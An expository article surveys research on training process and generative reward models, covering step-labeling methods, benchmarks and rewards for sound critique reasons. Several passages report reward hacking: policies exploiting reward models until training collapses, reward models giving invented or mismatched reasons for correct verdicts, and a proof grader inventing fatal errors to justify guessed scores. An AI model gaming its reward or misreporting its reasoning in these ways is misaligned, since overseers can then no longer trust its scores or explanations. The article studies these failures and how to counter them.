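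How developers combine the step scores also matters. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is valid. But a Monte Carlo score already predicts the outcome of the whole solution, so multiplying five scores of 0.8 gives 0.33 even though the latest estimate of success is still 0.8. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score works best for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or the minimum works better for the others. Their main Best-of-8 comparison used the product throughout, so it probably understated how well the Monte Carlo model could perform.

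Monte Carlo labels are a defensible choice for a developer who only wants to pick right answers. They are a weaker basis for written feedback, where "this step is correct" should mean that the step is valid.

### Several prompts and a known answer

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) avoid Monte Carlo estimation in *AURORA*. Their judge is again Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but its prompt includes the reference answer. This can be just the final result, so the judge still has to locate the error.

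Prompt wording can affect the labels, so the researchers use three prompts. Some contain a worked example, which varies from prompt to prompt, and others tell the judge to read the question again. The judge answers each prompt several times, and a majority vote settles the label for that prompt. The final label is the average over the prompts:

$$r = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{majority}(R_h)$$

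Here $H$ is the number of prompts and $R_h$ is the set of labels from prompt $h$. If the judge rejects the 8-dollar step under two prompts and accepts it under one, the label is 1/3. Averaging gave better labels than a plain vote across prompts, perhaps because the fractions preserve some of the judge's uncertainty. But if the judge misreads "each" under all three prompts, the label will be 1 and won't reflect any uncertainty.

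The student is a scalar process reward model. Half of its training examples include the reference answer, so it can work with or without one. It scored 74.3% on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues. Both teams used the same judge, but Zhang and colleagues checked it against Monte Carlo labels, while the student's developers gave it the reference answer and varied the prompt. The teams also used different problems and solutions, so the scores don't show which method yields better labels.

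The larger difference was on UniversalBench, a test that Tan and colleagues built themselves. It includes long solutions in which a model expresses doubt and changes its approach, and it scores every step instead of only the first error. Their model scored 74.5% there and Zhang and colleagues' model scored 65.6%. AURORA also labels every step, so this test suits its training data.

### Written checks that match human labels

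AURORA's training data contain labels but no explanations. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained student models on full written checks of solutions. They prompted a teacher model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to judge partial or complete solutions to problems from PRM800K by reasoning through each step and labeling it. They kept a check only if it had the right format, stayed under a length limit and matched the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which contained about 8,000 step labels.

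This filter is much stricter than one that checks a single verdict per solution. Suppose a teacher finds the error in 40% of flawed solutions and otherwise picks one of eight steps at random. By the earlier formula, the unsound share after filtering is 16%, compared with 43% if the teacher instead guesses between two verdicts. The filter is weak for solutions without an error, because a teacher that approves every step without checking it will pass. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that spurious checks may remain.

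The students outperformed scalar process reward models trained on all 712,000 labels of PRM800K, by up to 8 points on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. They had trained only on mathematics, but they also beat those models by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 points on code.

Part of the gain came from more reliable output. Before training, changing a few words in the prompt could move a model's score by 3 to 4 points. Many checks ended without a verdict because the model repeated itself, ran out of space or began to solve the problem from scratch. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points from 1,000 examples. It probably learned to finish a check in the required format, since it could hardly have learned that much mathematics from so few examples.

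In one printed check, the 14-billion-parameter student reviews a solution that calculates the surface area of a 4 by 2 by 2 block after a unit cube is cut from one corner. The student correctly confirms that the original area is 40 and gives the decisive reason, which is that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones. It then raises doubts about this result, looks for other approaches and judges the solution correct without resolving those doubts.

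### Checking steps by running code

For GenPRM, Zhao and colleagues had the teacher, QwQ-32B, analyse each step in words and write code to test it. A program ran the code and inserted the output, and the teacher continued from there. When the output contradicted the analysis, the teacher usually reconsidered until the two agreed. At the end, it gave the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it found none.

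The researchers compared the teacher's labels with their Monte Carlo ratios and dropped any solution where the two disagreed on even one step. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples. Some of the dropped solutions may have had no labeling error. If the teacher accepted the yearly price of cable because it was true, but the step failed under the ratio because it was unhelpful, each label would be right by its own definition.

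With several checks per step and an average over their scores, the 7-billion-parameter student outperformed the 72-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues on ProcessBench.

*Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) tests how much code helps with questions about tables by comparing a model trained with code to one trained on the same data without it. Code clearly improved the step labels and the choice of answers, but the fine-tuned models with code were not robust on unfamiliar datasets.

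Code can confirm that a calculation's result is correct without confirming that it was the right calculation to do. For the 8-dollar step, a program would multiply 10 by 0.8, print 8 and appear to support the solution. It would reveal the error only if the teacher had already worked out that both services cost 10 dollars and included that in the code.

### Planted errors

Developers can avoid labeling by planting errors in correct text, since they then know where each error is and what it is. Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) trained a step-level checker this way in *EVIGEN*, a system that predicts medical outcomes from patient records and explains its predictions. They took explanations the system had written for 1,800 patients and treated every step as correct. GPT-4o-mini then made 30 corrupted versions of each explanation, altering three to seven steps in each version.

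There were five types of alteration: an invented clinical claim, a changed number or detail, a vague statement in place of a specific one, a distortion of how much a piece of evidence mattered, and a citation to the wrong document. The researchers also paraphrased some of the other steps, so that the checker couldn't identify errors just by detecting that a step had been reworded. The finished set contained 167,400 explanations.

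On new planted errors, the checker scored a sound step higher than a corrupted one 97.8% of the time, and it named the right type of error for 88.2% of the steps it flagged.

Natural errors were much harder for the checker to detect. Llama-3.1-70B wrote ten explanations for each of 300 patients, and the checker ranked them. A language model judged whether the reasoning in each explanation followed from the quoted evidence. The explanations ranked last passed 42.3% of the time, compared with an average of 54.1% for the others, so the checker did detect some bad ones. But it was little help in finding the best, because those ranked first passed 56.7% of the time, only about four points above the average of all ten and below the 60.3% for those ranked second.

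The gap is large enough to make success on planted errors a poor guide to performance on natural ones, although the two tests don't measure quite the same thing. For example, the judge did not check for wrong citations, and it may have made mistakes. Li and colleagues describe the checker as a preliminary screening tool.

One probable reason is that a planted error clashes with the text around it. If someone changes the bundle price in a correct solution from 16 to 15 dollars, the next line still adds up to 26, and a checker can notice the mismatch without knowing the right price. In the original wrong solution, everything after the 8-dollar step is consistent with that step. A developer could reduce this difference by planting an error and having a model continue from there, though the model might then correct the error in a later step.

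### Steps that explore

An agent that analyses data may need to make mistakes to learn what a file contains, whereas a wrong step in mathematics is usually just wrong. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*. In one case, an agent asks for a column that doesn't exist and can use the error message to correct itself. Existing process reward models tend to give such steps very low scores. They also miss silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. In one example, an agent reports that it has drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map and saved the image. The reward model marks the step correct, although the zone is missing from the map.

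The researchers therefore use three labels: 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error the agent can correct, and 0 for an error that leads to a dead end. A language model first reviewed the steps and described the errors. People checked the explanations for the main categories of error, and the researchers used these explanations as examples in the prompt for DeepSeek-V3.2, which assigned the final labels. In 100 manual spot checks, 86% of its labels were right. The student, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 7,000 examples. It can run code and inspect files before scoring a step.

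The table gives accuracy on DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks, when each method chooses among 8 or 16 attempts.

| Method | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 37.1% | 38.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' 72B model | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| GenPRM, 32B | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Khalifa and colleagues' 14B model | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| DataPRM without code or the 0.5 label | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| DataPRM | 39.8% | 40.9% |

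All three mathematical reward models did worse than a simple vote, and the largest got worse when it had more attempts to choose from. Most of DataPRM's advantage over them seems to come from training on the right kind of task, because the version without code or the label for correctable errors already scored 38.9%. Access to the files and that label together added two points, or about nine tasks.

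Filtering didn't help when the researchers tried three filters that need no reference answers. With 16 attempts, the unfiltered data gave the best result, by 0.9 to 1.6 points. They conclude that variety matters more than purity. But the differences amount to only four to seven tasks, and with four attempts, one filter did better than no filtering. The safer reading is that these filters removed about as much useful data as bad data.

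Qiu and colleagues also used DataPRM to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Half the reward came from the final answer and half from the steps. The policy scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, outperforming a policy rewarded only for final answers.

### Training without any labels

All these methods start from known answers, human labels, a judge's written verdicts or planted errors. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use none of them in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measure how probable a language model finds those signs. Let $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ be the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

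$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

The score for no error is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all steps. Suppose the model gives a plus a probability of 0.6 after the 8-dollar step and 0.9 after each of the two remaining steps. An error at the first step has a probability of 0.4 and no error has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.49, so the solution would pass if it were scored by itself.

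The researchers therefore put several solutions with candidate labels into one text and score the labels together. The earlier solutions serve as examples for the later ones. If a neighbouring solution also leaves out an item and has a minus at that point, the probability of a plus after the 8-dollar step might fall to 0.4. An error there would then have a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.32 for no error. Reinforcement learning trains the student to propose labels with a high joint score.

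The score measures whether labels are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. The researchers found that it could be very high when every solution in the text had the same label, and they had to correct for this. A mistake that the model makes consistently could also score well and remain in the labels.

Both the scoring model and the student started as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The baseline in the table is the same model scoring one solution at a time.

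| ProcessBench score | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution at a time | 49.8% | 42.8% | 29.4% | 26.6% |
| Trained on joint scores | 58.3% | 52.6% | 42.7% | 39.8% |

The student gained most on the hardest problems. Its average of 48.4% is still well below the 56.5% of Zhang and colleagues' model trained on human labels and the 73.5% of their final 7-billion-parameter model. The baseline is also easy to beat, because it outputs signs without writing any reasoning first.

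This gap disappears in Best-of-8. The unsupervised model averaged 60.1% on three mathematical tests, and the same model trained on human labels averaged 60.0%. Eight other supervised reward models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so Best-of-8 barely distinguishes between them.

Gadetsky and colleagues then trained policies against both versions of the reward model. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the policy, the unsupervised version gave an average accuracy of 47.3%, compared with 43.2% for a reward based on the known final answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training against the supervised version collapsed within 50 iterations because the policy learned to exploit the reward model, while training against the unsupervised version ran to the end. A third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually exploited both. The researchers have not established why the unsupervised version is more robust.

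## What inaccurate explanations do to the reward model

True explanations are harder to produce than correct verdicts, and most developers use only the verdict. If a reward model rejects the streaming solution, it may not matter whether its explanation cites the uncounted service or an invented discount. Experiments on this question disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how easily a model can reach the correct verdict without checking anything.

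### Sound reasoning in the training data

Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, varied the share of sound reasoning in a reward model's training data while keeping the amount of data constant. The result applies to written critiques only by analogy, because their reward model output only a score and the reasoning was part of the solutions it learned to score. In both cases, false reasons enter the training data under a correct label.

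Llama-2 7B wrote solutions to yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. The final answer was right in 59% of the solutions, but GPT-4, working from the relevant facts, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those with the right answer. Labeling by final answer therefore marked about four solutions with flawed reasoning as correct for every one with valid reasoning.

The researchers built three training sets. In the worst, the "correct" examples were wrong solutions whose final answers had been replaced with the right ones. In the ordinary set, any solution with the right answer counted as correct. In the best, GPT-4 had also approved the reasoning. At test time, the reward model chose among five solutions to each question: one with valid reasoning, two with the right answer but flawed reasoning, and two with the wrong answer. Choosing at random would select the valid solution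 20% of the time and a solution with the right answer 60% of the time.

After training on the worst set, the reward model found the valid solution about as often as it would by chance. The researchers then replaced the ordinary examples with validated ones, 10% at a time. As they did, the reward model found the valid solution more often, but its accuracy on final answers barely changed.

GPT-4 approved both the training examples and the valid test solutions, so the reward model may partly have learned GPT-4's particular standards. A second experiment reduces this worry because Llama-2 chose each training example, using a knockout tournament among eight solutions that reached the right answer.

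| Test | Valid solution found, ordinary data | Valid solution found, tournament winners | Right answer, ordinary data | Right answer, tournament winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 38.9% | 53.1% | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| StrategyQA (combining facts) | 30.1% | 39.0% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| DROP (arithmetic about a text) | 36.0% | 40.9% | 45.8% | 46.9% |

The gain in finding valid reasoning was smallest on DROP, probably because lucky answers are rare in arithmetic. Kawabata and Sugawara also found that larger tournaments made the reward model worse. Llama-2 tended to prefer longer texts, and this bias grew with every round.

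### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the damage

A benchmark that checks only answers can't detect this difference. In the test with five solutions, a reward model that recognises right answers but ignores the reasoning would score 100% on answers but find the valid solution a third of the time. A model that always found the valid solution would get the same 100% score.

Another weakness of preference benchmarks is that their responses are fixed. If the better response in a benchmark usually has tidier formatting, a reward model that rewards formatting will score well. But a policy trained against that reward model can add formatting without improving the content, and formatting then stops predicting quality.

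*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) reports a case that fits this account. Two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within a point of each other on three preference benchmarks. The researchers used each to train a policy from Qwen3-8B. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed. On HelpSteer3, the reasons RRM-32B gave for its correct verdicts failed to match a reference explanation 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

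Comparing these two models can't establish the cause, because they also differ in size and training. The same researchers ran a more informative controlled comparison, in which they trained Qwen3-14B once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with a reward that also required the reasons to match the reference.

| Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 | Verdict accuracy | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons |
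|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Reward for the verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Verdict-only training made the verdicts slightly better but the reasons worse. The reasons don't always get worse, though, since the mismatch rate of an 8-billion-parameter model barely changed (45.8% before and 44.6% after). Policies trained against reward models that had learned from both verdicts and reasons also did better in science, coding, instruction following and general tasks.

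Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations with the correct label in its prompt, except for the HelpSteer3 data, which came with human reviews. Explanations written this way were evidently good enough here to serve as a standard of comparison, which is less demanding than training a student to imitate them word for word.

### Rewarding reasons that match people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used human reasons as the standard. GPT-5 first split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate, concrete reasons. The model under test then listed five reasons in order of importance, followed by its verdict. Another language model scored how well human reason $i$ matched model reason $j$, with $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. For $N$ comparisons, where comparison $k$ has $n_k$ human reasons, rationale consistency is

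$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{n_k} \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

The pairing $\pi$ can use each reason only once, so one broad reason can't earn credit for several specific ones.

In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips that convey the idea of playing in advance. Response A leaves out the name, adds hashtags and exceeds the limit. Response B keeps to the limit and names the product but leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly prefer B. o3 gives three of the four reasons that humans gave, including the missing name and the broken limit. o3-mini gives none of them and instead praises B's emojis and its heading about staying under 100 characters, without checking the length.

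Across the whole test, the two models had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The researchers use "deceptive alignment" to mean only that a model gives wrong reasons for right verdicts, though the term usually refers to a model that conceals its aims.

Even the best models scored only around 0.4. This doesn't mean that 60% of their reasons were false, because the measure, like critique matching, gives no credit for a true reason that the person left out and doesn't directly penalise a false one. The measure seems stable, since replacing the model that matches the reasons hardly changed the scores.

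For training, the researchers used a variant called average precision, which gives more credit to matches near the top of the list. With $n$ human reasons, it is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\, I_k$$

where $I_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason has a match and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of matched reasons among the first $k$. Suppose there are four human reasons and two matches. If the matches are in first and third place, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. In fourth and fifth place, they earn only (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. The reward is this score multiplied by 1 for a right verdict and by 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky verdict with no matching reason earns nothing.

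| Rationale consistency | Before training | Reward for the verdict | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing, other annotators | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Some of the rise from 25% to 37% is expected, because training rewarded nearly the same thing that the test measures. On creative writing, the combined reward improved the original model by only 1.4 points, while the verdict-only reward caused a seven-point drop. That drop came with a rise, from 18% to 62%, in the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other. With the combined reward, such reasons almost disappeared.

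Better reasons also improved the verdicts on other tests. The combined reward raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter reward model from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, which contains difficult knowledge and reasoning tasks. During training, however, both versions had earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts, so developers who watched only that reward would see no reason to prefer either version. A likely explanation is that shortcuts work as well as real checks on familiar data but fail on unfamiliar tasks.

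Wang and colleagues then trained a policy against each version of the reward model. On Arena Hard v2, a test made up of demanding user requests, the policy's creative-writing score was 62.0% with the verdict-only version and 69.1% with the combined one. On the other hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The researchers suggest that creative prompts benefit more because they often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a superficial judge doesn't check.

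When the reward model was rewarded only for its reasons, it learned to give verdicts that contradicted them, because its reward didn't depend on the verdict.

### Extending human critiques to data with only labels

These rewards need a reference explanation for every example. Li and colleagues had human critiques for only a fifth of their pairs, so they trained a helper, MetaCritic, to supply criteria for the rest. Developers need MetaCritic only during training.

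Qwen3.7-Max first turned the human critiques into short lists of key points. One part of MetaCritic learned to write such a list from the user's request and the two responses, without seeing the critique or the label. For the advertisements, a key point might be that response A omits the product's name. The other part learned to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect in a given critique. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique's score is

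$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that matches two points, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7 = 0.57. If it had omitted the misstated point instead, it would have scored 4/6 = 0.67. A false claim about a listed point therefore lowers the score more than omitting that point, while an invented fault that isn't on the list doesn't affect the score.

A wrong verdict receives a reward of 0, and a right one receives $1 + 0.5q$, where $q$ is the quality of the reasons. Unlike with the reward used by Wang and colleagues, a right verdict with worthless reasons still receives a reward, and good reasons increase it by up to 50%.

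The reward model writes eight critiques of each pair. If all eight reach the wrong verdict, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. In that case, EnGRICH has the model revise one of the critiques using the key points and their marks, without showing it the correct verdict. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original and is treated in training as a response to the ordinary prompt. This works much like a reference-supplied prompt, and it recovers some of the hard cases that verdict filtering drops.

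MetaCritic also keeps learning during this training. On pairs with only a label, a list of key points gets a higher reward if critiques with correct verdicts score higher against it than critiques with incorrect ones.

The table compares average scores on seven benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained all the models themselves, including those based on earlier methods.

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
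|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdict | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Verdict and rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Verdict and critique matching | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The two earlier ways of rewarding reasons, rationale consistency and critique matching, give almost the same results here as the verdict-only reward. For rationale consistency, this is partly because the method could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. Critique matching had all 60,000 pairs and still barely changed the average. So rewarding reasons doesn't reliably improve verdicts, and the result depends on the details of the method.

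Removing EnGRICH's reward for key points raised the share of Gemma's right verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8% and lowered its benchmark average from 70.3 to 68.2. When the researchers stopped MetaCritic's list-writing part from learning after its initial training on human critiques, the average fell to 66.7, slightly below the average with the verdict-only reward. Criteria learned from one set of human critiques can evidently mislead on other kinds of data unless they are updated.

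On pairs without critiques, only the label guides adaptation, so the lists could come to include more points that predict the winner but aren't true. GPT-5.5 checked samples and found that the lists had become more accurate, which is some evidence against this.

Policies trained for 100 steps against the Gemma reward models show a similar pattern. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the score fell from 84.8 to 83.7 with the verdict-only version and rose to 87.1 with EnGRICH. The creative writing score rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the verdict-only version and to 21.4 with EnGRICH.

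### Where rewarding the verdict is enough

In mathematics, rewarding a model only for its verdict on the final answer can make it much better at checking the steps. In TIPS, the method introduced in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts, labels every step and then judges the final answer. It earns 1 if that judgement is right and 0 otherwise, and no one checks its step labels.

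With only 3,200 labeled solutions for training, scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model finds the first wrong step, rose sharply.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3% | 85.2% |

The second result is well above the 78.3% scored by the 72-billion-parameter process reward model that Alibaba's researchers trained on filtered step labels. Part of the 25-point gain may come from more reliable output. Before training, the Thinking model scored 52% on grade-school problems but 70% on the harder problems from MATH, which suggests that something other than difficulty lowered its grade-school score.

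Better general problem-solving doesn't explain the gain. When Fan and colleagues trained the Instruct model to solve problems instead of judging solutions, its ProcessBench score fell by a point. The improvement again barely showed in best-of-8 selection, where the Thinking model's accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

Two annotators with PhD-level training also read the trained Instruct model's feedback on 60 solutions. The model located the first error in 47 of them and explained it correctly in 38 of those 47 (63% of all 60), even though the reward had never depended on the location or the explanation. The annotators didn't read the model's feedback from before training, so the audit can't show how much the explanations improved.

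One of the printed examples shows why this can work. The problem is to calculate 0 raised to an enormous positive power. The solution misapplies the rule that a positive number raised to the power 0 equals 1, and so gets 1. A model can judge the answer wrong by detecting that the solution reversed the rule. There are few other signs of the error, because the solution reads smoothly.

Fan and colleagues express the conditions for this transfer as an inequality. Let $D$ be the correct verdict, $Y$ the true step labels, $R$ the model's internal representation before it starts writing, and $Z$ its written thoughts. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, $P_e$ is the rate of wrong verdicts, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with that probability. The information about the steps that the written thoughts add is then at least

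$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The first term is large when the verdict is hard to guess at a glance, and the last is small when the step labels determine the verdict. Suppose the first guess about a mathematical solution is a coin flip, so $H(D \mid R)$ is 1 bit. If the final error rate is 10% and the step labels fully determine the verdict, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

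The same reasoning applies to a preference, with the points in favour of each response in place of steps. If surface features give the right choice 80% of the time, the first term is only 0.72 bits. If the final error rate is also 20%, the second term cancels the first and the bound is zero. The reward model can then receive its full share of rewards without writing anything informative, which would explain the decline that Wang and colleagues observed.

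The inequality is weaker than it looks, because a verdict alone can satisfy it. In mathematics, the statement "this solution is wrong" carries information about the steps, since it implies that at least one is invalid, but it doesn't identify which one. Locating an error among eight equally likely steps takes three bits, more than a yes-or-no verdict can supply. The evidence that TIPS teaches models to locate errors therefore comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

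Those experiments also show where the method fails. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging final answers, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell, apparently because the model had found a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions. A version of the same model that had first learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved at both tasks. The method also needed written reasoning. When the Instruct model had to output labels without reasoning, its ProcessBench score rose by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned first.

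Gains were smaller for agents that use tools, where accuracy in finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, in which case no single step is clearly wrong. The verdict also depends less on whether each step is correct in Olympiad-level mathematics, where a reward based on the final answer counts many flawed solutions as good.

### Checking the reported faults in proofs

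Proofs are an intermediate case. Their validity depends on their steps, but a reward model can still guess an expert's score without checking those steps. Shao and colleagues faced this problem with DeepSeekMath-V2, whose reward model gives each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The original reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ is the reward model's. The model could therefore give a proof 0 on a guess, invent a fatal error to justify the score, and earn the full reward if the expert also gave 0.

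With $s$ for the expert's score and $s'$ for the reward model's, the full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for output in the required form and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the second model's rating. A correct score with an analysis that is only half sound earns 0.5 instead of 1. This reward improved the analyses without changing the accuracy of the scores, the same pattern that Kawabata and Sugawara found.

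The researchers also used true fault reports to label new proofs. A single analysis may miss a subtle error, so they sampled many. If each analysis had a 20% chance of finding a real error, at least one of sixteen independent analyses would find it 97% of the time. But if each had a 10% chance of inventing a fault, at least one of the sixteen would report a fault in a sound proof 81% of the time. Unless the reasons were checked, sampling more analyses would therefore cause more sound proofs to be rejected.

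The second check separates the two cases. Each analysis that reports a fault is assessed several times, and it counts only if most of the assessments confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no fault is confirmed, it gets 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with those of experts.

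The researchers also trained a policy to write proofs and evaluate them. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the self-evaluation 24%. A policy that submits a worthless proof and accurately describes its faults earns 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. With extensive sampling and revision, the finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues don't report results for a policy trained without the check on reported faults, so the check's contribution to that score is unknown.
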